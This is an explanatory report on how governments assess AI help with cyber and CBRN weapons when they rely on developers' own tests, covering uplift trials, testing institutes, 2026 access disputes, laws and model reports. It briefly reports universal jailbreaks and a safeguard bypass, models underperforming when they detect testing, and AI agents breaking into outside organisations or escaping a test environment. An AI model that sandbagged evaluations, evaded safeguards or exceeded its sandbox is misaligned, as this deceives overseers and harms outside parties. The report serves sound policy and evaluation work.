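# National AI weapons-risk assessments that rest on developers' own tests

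## What is a national AI weapons-risk assessment, and who would review it?

A national AI weapons-risk assessment is a government's stated judgement, with supporting evidence, of how much artificial intelligence (AI) models could help someone attack computer systems or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The models are mostly general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer scientific questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build the most capable models and also run many of the tests of what they can do. A government writing an assessment therefore has to decide how much of a company's account to accept.

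Anyone who reads the assessment later has to work out how much of it came from developers' own tests. That reader might be a reviewer, an expert who examines a national assessment for an international body or a group of states. Such review is still largely a proposal. Scientists already summarise research on AI risk for governments, and some states and companies have promised to publish test results in a common format, but no international body appears to collect and check states' assessments.

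### What an assessment has to establish

A test score is only one part of assessing risk. A government needs to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, who might misuse it, and what other obstacles they would face.

The evidence on AI capabilities is fairly extensive, at least in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Testers have studied chemical risks less.

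Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that developers add to stop a model from helping with harm. They have improved, but researchers still find ways around them. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards entirely. An assessment of such a model has to assume that a determined person can use its full abilities.

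Who the likely misuser is matters because a model's help may only save a practised virologist time, but may get a novice past a step that would otherwise have ended the attempt. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which of these effects is larger. They also report that some experts think novices still face serious obstacles in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Some of those obstacles depend on national policy, such as whether suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, so two governments could reasonably draw different conclusions about their own exposure from the same test result. An attack on computer systems needs no pathogen or laboratory, so the risk depends more on the model's ability and its safeguards.

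### The three main kinds of test

A developer evaluation is a test that a company designs, runs or pays for to assess its own model's dangerous abilities or safeguards. Companies publish the results alongside a release in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Outside testers use much the same methods.

The cheapest method is a question benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers give every model in the same way. For example, CyberGym asks an AI agent to reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), preview versions of 2026 models succeeded on 83.1% of them, compared with 22.6% a year earlier. Benchmarks allow quick comparison, but a model may have memorised published answers during training, and once scores approach 100%, the benchmark can no longer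 distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

Experts can also try to get harmful help from a model, a practice called red-teaming. A biologist or security specialist plays the adversary, rewording refused requests and giving the model tools. The effort that goes into this is called elicitation, and the result depends on it. When a tester reports that a model gave no useful help, the model may be weak or the tester may have stopped too early. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them, and in experiments models have performed worse on tests than in other settings.

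An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know. Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, such as web search. Researchers give one group of participants a model, give another group only the internet, and compare the two. Because real weapons work could break national law or a treaty, they usually substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not use all the help available.

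People who succeed at a task on a computer may still fail at it in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Novices, half of them with AI models, attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped to pay for the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Trials on this scale are slow. This one tested models from the middle of 2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

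Earlier uplift studies mostly found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that soon went out of date. More recent evidence suggests that models do provide real help, though Bengio and colleagues still call for larger studies.

### How one result reaches a reviewer

A company's finding about its own product has already appeared in a scientific synthesis that dozens of governments receive. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 before release. According to the synthesis, by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's threshold for CBRN capability, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. It therefore released the model under a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Bengio and colleagues cite the same Anthropic document for an uplift study in which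 AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

Suppose a government without a testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes a national assessment. Its officials read the model report, or the synthesis, and write that advanced models can give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. That sentence is defensible, but it omits the qualifications that gave the finding its meaning: the version of the model, the absence of safeguards, the use of stand-in tasks, the internet-only comparison group, and the company's careful "could not rule out". A reviewer in another country who reads the assessment would then see the claim as a government's statement, not as a company's qualified finding.

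The sentence has lost its provenance, the record of who ran the test, on which model version, with what access, and who checked it. Without that record, a reviewer may be reading the company's own conclusion under a government's name without any way to know it. The reviewer also cannot tell whether anyone made an independent check, meaning a test or verification whose design, conduct and publication the developer does not control. One remedy would be a claim register, a table that lists every factual claim in an assessment with its provenance.

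The developer's result may still be correct. Developers know their training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests, and outsiders usually do not. The problem is that the assessment depends on the developer. The United Nations panel concluded that companies largely design the methods by which others judge their safety, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. It added that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For those countries, the hypothetical above may be the normal case.

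### What exists so far

The newest international commitment dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted heads of government and company executives, many of them by video. The text they signed appears under two titles, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Signatories of the Paris Declaration commit to building a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, especially for cyber and CBRN misuse. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Developers promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent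 evaluators, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The declaration also covers shutdown mechanisms, information sharing about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

A common format would help reviewers compare results, but weapons findings are the ones a signatory is most likely to call sensitive. Bengio and colleagues note that testers already report biological and chemical results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely. The declaration also does not require published findings to record who ran the test, or require states to submit weapons-risk assessments for others to examine.

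The declaration also has limited reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies as signatories and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks real force. The Dutch government lists nine states, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to a Canadian statement in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so the governments best placed to demand test results have made no commitments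 under the declaration.

Neither of the two international scientific bodies reviews what states submit. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and according to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. Its independent writers synthesise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, comment on drafts, but the writers make the final decisions about content.

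The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual summary report, with thematic briefs where needed. The panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes the military domain. The panel takes that exclusion to cover malicious use of biology and chemistry wherever it concerns military matters, so an assessment of another state's weapons programme would fall outside its remit. It published its preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation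 than it would be if they had separate leadership.

The panel has offered to take on new tasks if member states assign them, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms during the eighty-second session, so review of national assessments could be added. For now, none of these arrangements obliges a state to submit one, and no other agreement in force appears to. The closest is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents without a peaceful justification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange data to build confidence, and in 1991 set up a group of government experts to study possible verification measures. The exchange covers permitted biological activities, and the parties designed it decades before anyone had to consider whether AI models could help develop weapons.

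### Could states agree on more?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) draws on the history of arms control to argue that a new agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic. Leaders in Washington and Moscow negotiated after the Cuban Missile Crisis because they remembered world war and feared another. Lewis sees no such shared fear today. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and China appears to believe it can manage those risks without pausing development. Even if China were willing to negotiate, it might do so mainly to slow the United States. Lewis writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

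Every additional party makes agreement harder, so Lewis rules out the United Nations as a starting point. But Russia, Europe and perhaps India would resent a deal between only the United States and China. Biology is also hard to police from a distance, because the same equipment can brew beer or grow a weapon. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons production there. He would rather ask what needs to be added to existing agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

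Advocates of cooperation read the same history differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that extreme, shared risks can move even rival powers to cooperate, as they did in arms control, provided each can verify that the others comply. That condition is hard to meet, and the paper concedes that researchers have yet to examine many practical questions of verification in detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that governments need to strengthen old frameworks and create new ones because biotechnology is outpacing multilateral arrangements that are outdated and under-resourced. Citing open-source models, the Pacific Forum urges the United States, China and other partners to work more closely on biological risk.

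In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton argues that the two presidents should start work on an agreement at once. Paxton agrees with Lewis that states act on their perceptions of each other, but draws the opposite conclusion. If American companies and politicians talk of AI supremacy while shutting China out, Beijing may suspect hostile intent in biology as well, and each side's precautions will then alarm the other. As evidence that the danger has become concrete, Paxton cites Anthropic and Google, which had just reported users seeking help that could support biological weapons work. The argument is conditional on those reports being correct, so the case for an agreement also depends on information from developers.

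Willing states could take a more modest route between the two camps by exchanging national assessments. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions favoured measures that can survive geopolitical tension, such as pragmatic engagement and norm-setting, and an exchange of assessments would fit that description. Lewis's points about motive and numbers have less force against an exchange than against a treaty, because an exchange would not restrain anyone's AI development and could begin without China or Russia.

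His point about verification still holds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a useful comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet-designed missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat against an objective standard, but no comparable method yet exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI model before it happens. A reviewer without access to the model would have to work from documents, and in many countries the most informative ones would come from the developer.

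## Which governments can test models themselves?

The United Nations panel concluded that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. To get its own results, a government also needs computers to test on, access to the model and, if the developer refuses, a legal power to demand access or evidence. A country can have some of these and lack others. In September 2026, for example, Britain had one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, but Anthropic still released a new model to approved partners without letting that team examine it first.

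### Staff and computing power

Skilled staff matter because a model's score depends on how well testers draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the computing the basic one needed, so good staff can save a government money on computing.

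When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let the model process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a simulated attack. Performance was still rising at that limit, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A tester with a much smaller budget would have underestimated how dangerous the model was. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the tester needs money, or free or discounted access from the developer, more than it needs hardware.

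Testing models on biology requires different staff. AISI used people with doctorates to set a human baseline, and checked in a laboratory whether some of the models' procedures were feasible. Many countries already employ such scientists. It is probably harder to bring them together with people who know how to get the most out of a language model.

### The two established testers

By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems. It wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Specialists with doctorates scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first outscored the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the lead was almost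 90%.

AISI also measured uplift and found that non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In separate studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks in a real laboratory. The laboratory finding would matter most to a weapons assessment, but AISI has published the fewest details about it.

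On safeguards, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested up to then. One system took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Developers may have since moved ahead of the testers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that no tester, including AISI, had yet found a universal jailbreak for its model Fable 5.

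AISI acknowledges that its access is limited. It usually reaches a model through the developer's interface, often without the means to retrain it, so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. It also leaves out the names of models and companies, so reviewers cannot check whether its biology scores agree with the model report for a particular product.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, may get a closer look at models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure underlying ability without first having to get past refusals. Specialists from other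 parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The figures of 30 for AISI and 40 for CAISI are not comparable, because AISI counts systems and CAISI counts evaluations. NIST's announcement gave the total number of evaluations but no results.

CAISI is in a weak legal position because it cannot compel a company to submit a model or block a release. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, it has fewer than 200 staff and works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Any of the five can withdraw. CAISI's staffing has also been precarious. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. A government that wants people with first-hand experience of advanced models will mostly have to recruit them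 from the companies it tests.

### Europe and the other institutes

Two bodies do this work for the European Union. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun testing advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission is also building a secure testing platform with its Joint Research Centre. The target date is the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

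ENISA's terms for the Anthropic model allow only defensive use, so Europeans may learn more from its work about flaws in their own software than about how much the model would help an attacker. As a cybersecurity agency, ENISA is also unlikely to produce results on biological or chemical weapons.

Several other governments have an institute with a similar name and a much smaller public record of weapons testing:

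- Japan placed its institute inside a public information-technology agency in 2024.
- South Korea put its own in a state electronics research institute the same year.
- Singapore relies on a centre at Nanyang Technological University.
- Canada started with C$50 million over five years.
- India chose a network of universities and other partners.
- Australia announced its institute only in November 2025.
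- China has an association of existing research bodies in place of a single institute.

Many of these institutes have concentrated on guidance, research grants and joint exercises, including tests of how models behave in different languages. This work builds skills that could help them run harder tests, but it still falls well short of a biology programme with private question sets and laboratory trials. China may be closer to having such a programme than its association suggests, since the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of Chinese and foreign models that cover biological, chemical and cyber risks.

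The premise that most governments cannot test models needs some adjustment. Around a dozen governments, counting the EU's members as one, have some kind of testing staff. Over several years, Britain and the United States have shown publicly that they can test the most capable closed models for weapons risks, though both rely on the developers' consent.

### Who has published a national assessment?

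Three government documents come close to a national assessment, and each uses evidence obtained in a different way. AISI's trends report relies mainly on the institute's own tests. It covers what models can do and how well their safeguards hold up, but not who would misuse a model or what other obstacles they would face. AISI also warns against reading the report as a forecast.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does make that kind of judgement. In May 2025 it published its view of how AI would change the cyber threat up to 2027. The centre says its assessments combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. This is a sensible method, but a foreign reader cannot tell which parts came from the companies.

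The third document is a 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A presidential order had required the department to consult private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators, among others. Developers advised on the report, which does not go through test results model by model.

There may be more assessments than these three clear examples, since governments may have published others that get little attention abroad, and classified ones would not be publicly known. All three come from countries with their own testing bodies, so they don't show how a government without one should handle developers' results.

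### The access dispute of 2026

The events of 2026 showed that even a strong tester can quickly lose its access. Britain's AISI had access at first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to a group of vetted organisations, Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. AISI tested it and published its findings the same month.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI added that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for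 setting off alarms, so the result shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly protected systems, but not how well it would do against well-protected ones.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation of an attack, this one on an industrial control system. A newer version then solved that one too, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A national assessment that quoted the April result would have needed correcting within weeks, and only a government with continuing access could have known that.

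On June 9th Anthropic released two versions of its next model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer. On June 12th the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

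The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) played down the discovery on the grounds that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This may well be accurate, but it is the developer's public account of a government body's verdict.

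The legal theory behind the order may outlast the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes the theory as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export, but its letter to Anthropic treated remote access to a model as requiring a licence. If that reading survives, a British or Japanese official who tests an American model over the internet is receiving an export, and the US government could stop the test with a letter. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

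On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's finding that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, saw this as the start of a trend and thought it unserious for Britain to plan around AISI for more than another two years. But AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 could also be one company's decision rather than a trend.

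Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos by June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make that access secure. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was already out by then, but ENISA did not have it. OpenAI had given the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, so the delay was not inevitable. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with more safeguards could give quite different results.

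Later in September the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on the 22nd. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives one explanation, that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official gave a blunter reason, "Because they’re American companies", which Stan (2026) features prominently in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request appears to put American testing first without permanently excluding Britain. But new models arrive every few weeks, so a tester who has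 to wait may still be too late to influence a release.

The White House soon reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models but, when asked whether the arrangement would last, advised anyone who relies on another country's technology to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models. If AISI cannot count on access, smaller government testers have even less reason to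 expect it.

### What governments can demand by law

Legal powers could replace some of this goodwill. The most important so far are in the EU's AI Act, the code of practice that helps developers comply with it, and two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act).

| Law or code | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Does it require outside testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
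| EU AI Act | Documents on request, reports of serious incidents, and access if the Commission decides to evaluate the model | The Commission, through its AI Office | No, but the Commission may test the model itself or appoint independent experts |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A safety framework and a detailed risk report on each covered model | The AI Office | Yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments for new models, and incident reports | Mostly the public; incident reports go to the state | No, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
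| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | The public and the state | No |

Only the EU's AI Act gives a government the right to examine a model against the developer's wishes. The relevant rules cover general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, mainly those trained with the most computing power. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a misuser might, but can use their own staff. If a developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied, the European Commission can demand access to the model and run its own evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

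These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Months earlier, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission would use them to get access to Mythos if necessary. ENISA received Mythos 5 five weeks after the powers took effect. It is unclear whether the law was the reason, because the Commission has not said whether the threat made a difference and Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June. ENISA got access by negotiation, so its case also doesn't show how fast the compulsory route would work.

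The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This may become the first real case under the AI Act. The investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Weapons tests often take place before release, so the answer could affect how early the Commission can demand evidence about a dangerous model.

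The code of practice goes further than the Act on testing. Developers who sign it agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign can try to comply with the Act in some other way.

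The Commission holds these powers for the whole EU. A member state that wants evidence for its national assessment has to ask the Commission to act, and even then it might not get to see the confidential material.

The American state laws require developers to publish information, so a ministry in Nairobi can read what a developer discloses under California's law as easily as an official in Sacramento can. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both, the developer writes the summary, and California lets it leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety or national security. Weapons results are likely candidates for omission. The required disclosure of how far outsiders took part gives some provenance, which an official could copy into a claim register.

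South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to assess and manage risks and report to the government. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, although the assessment has focused on the content they produce. Most other countries can only ask developers to cooperate. Campaigners such as Ed Newton-Rex responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by calling for compulsory independent tests, but a law in a small market has little force if developers can decline to sell there.

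### Why open-weight models are the exception

These access problems don't apply to open-weight models. A government can run one on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes, without telling the developer. Once it has a copy, an export order or policy change can't take away its access.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The evaluation covered cyber ability and resistance to misuse. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek because the weights were public. It also named the models it tested, so another government could download the same versions and check the results.

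The tests can also be more thorough than many tests of closed models. With the safeguards removed, a government can retrain the model on specialist material and measure the capabilities that would be available to a skilled misuser. AISI often cannot do this with closed models.

AISI's trends report estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the closed models at the frontier, which limits what a government can learn about closed models from testing open ones. The lower figure comes from an index of common benchmarks and the higher one from longer, more practical tasks. AISI suspects that developers outside the leading group tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Eight months is probably the safer assumption for weapons work and cyberattacks, which involve long chains of steps.

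A government can sometimes use an open model to check a claim about a closed one. Defending Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the software flaws that had alarmed the US government. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, regularly publishes the weights of its K2 models. A government with the Amazon report and a copy of Kimi could have checked that part of Anthropic's claim without anyone's permission. It could not have checked what else Fable 5 might do once someone had bypassed its safeguards.

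A government still needs staff and computers to test open models. The largest ones require expensive hardware, and a country without biologists who understand the relevant work will learn little from a model's answers on biology. But governments can hire experts, rent hardware, or share both with their neighbours. A group of small states could run a joint testing team and begin with open models. To test the newest closed models, they would still need a company's consent and, since June 2026, perhaps the United States government's as well.

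## What do developers report about weapons risk, and what do they leave out?

A government that cannot test a closed model can still read the developer's model report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish conclusions about weapons risk and at least some of the results behind them. The conclusions are the easiest part to quote, so they are the most likely to end up in a national assessment. But each company defines its own thresholds, and an outsider can only partly reconstruct the tests.

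### What the latest reports conclude

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

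The two verdicts may not mean quite the same thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. An official who wants to know whether the risk has grown since June therefore has to compare the threshold definitions as well as the verdicts.

OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. A model is High, roughly, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, kept the model at High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses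 the results as indicators for both fields. A ministry that cites the rating as a finding about chemical weapons would therefore be relying mostly on biological tests.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for High from those used for Critical, and adds a third group of "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the simulation would be worrying, so readers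 cannot tell how a result would affect the rating.

Google DeepMind's category is wider and includes radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this version introduced "tracked" levels, which call for some assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN risk but came out five months before that change. It can't support a claim about a Google model from the second half of 2026. Google DeepMind publishes its results in full in safety reports and in summary in model cards, so an official should check which of the two a quotation comes from.

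### How the scores lead to a rating

The GPT-6 Astra report shows how much judgement goes into a rating. OpenAI used four question benchmarks to assess the High level. For three, it set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, which covers practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, it used the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score adjusted for refusals |
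|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column counts refusals as correct answers, so that a refusal isn't taken as a lack of knowledge. On the know-how test, this raises GPT-6 Astra's score from well below the experts' to well above it. Both numbers are accurate, but an official who copied only the first would report that the model does worse than experts. On published protocols, the model scores below the experts either way, and OpenAI still kept it at High. The company also suspects that the last two tests are close to saturation, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores, and may retire them.

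To test whether the model reached the Critical level, OpenAI asked it to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. The model scored below the threshold on all four tests. On one it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor's 0.529. OpenAI says the thresholds for the other three are difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them. The "below Critical" result therefore depends on provisional thresholds that the company set itself.

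The experiments are also stand-ins for actual weapons work. One, for example, uses viruses that infect only bacteria, which makes it safer to run but less directly relevant to a weapon. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that weapons work needs the same skills.

The choice of benchmarks can determine whether a new model looks better or worse at biology than its predecessor. SecureBio, a nonprofit that researches biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI reported the results. The model set a record on SecureBio's virology test, but on a test of highly specialised biology it scored 61.6%, down from its predecessor's 67.6%. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools, it reached 83% of their original performance, up from 69%.

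None of these tests measures what a person achieves with the model's help. Measuring that requires an uplift trial, and results so far are mixed. AI models helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in completing the core laboratory work.

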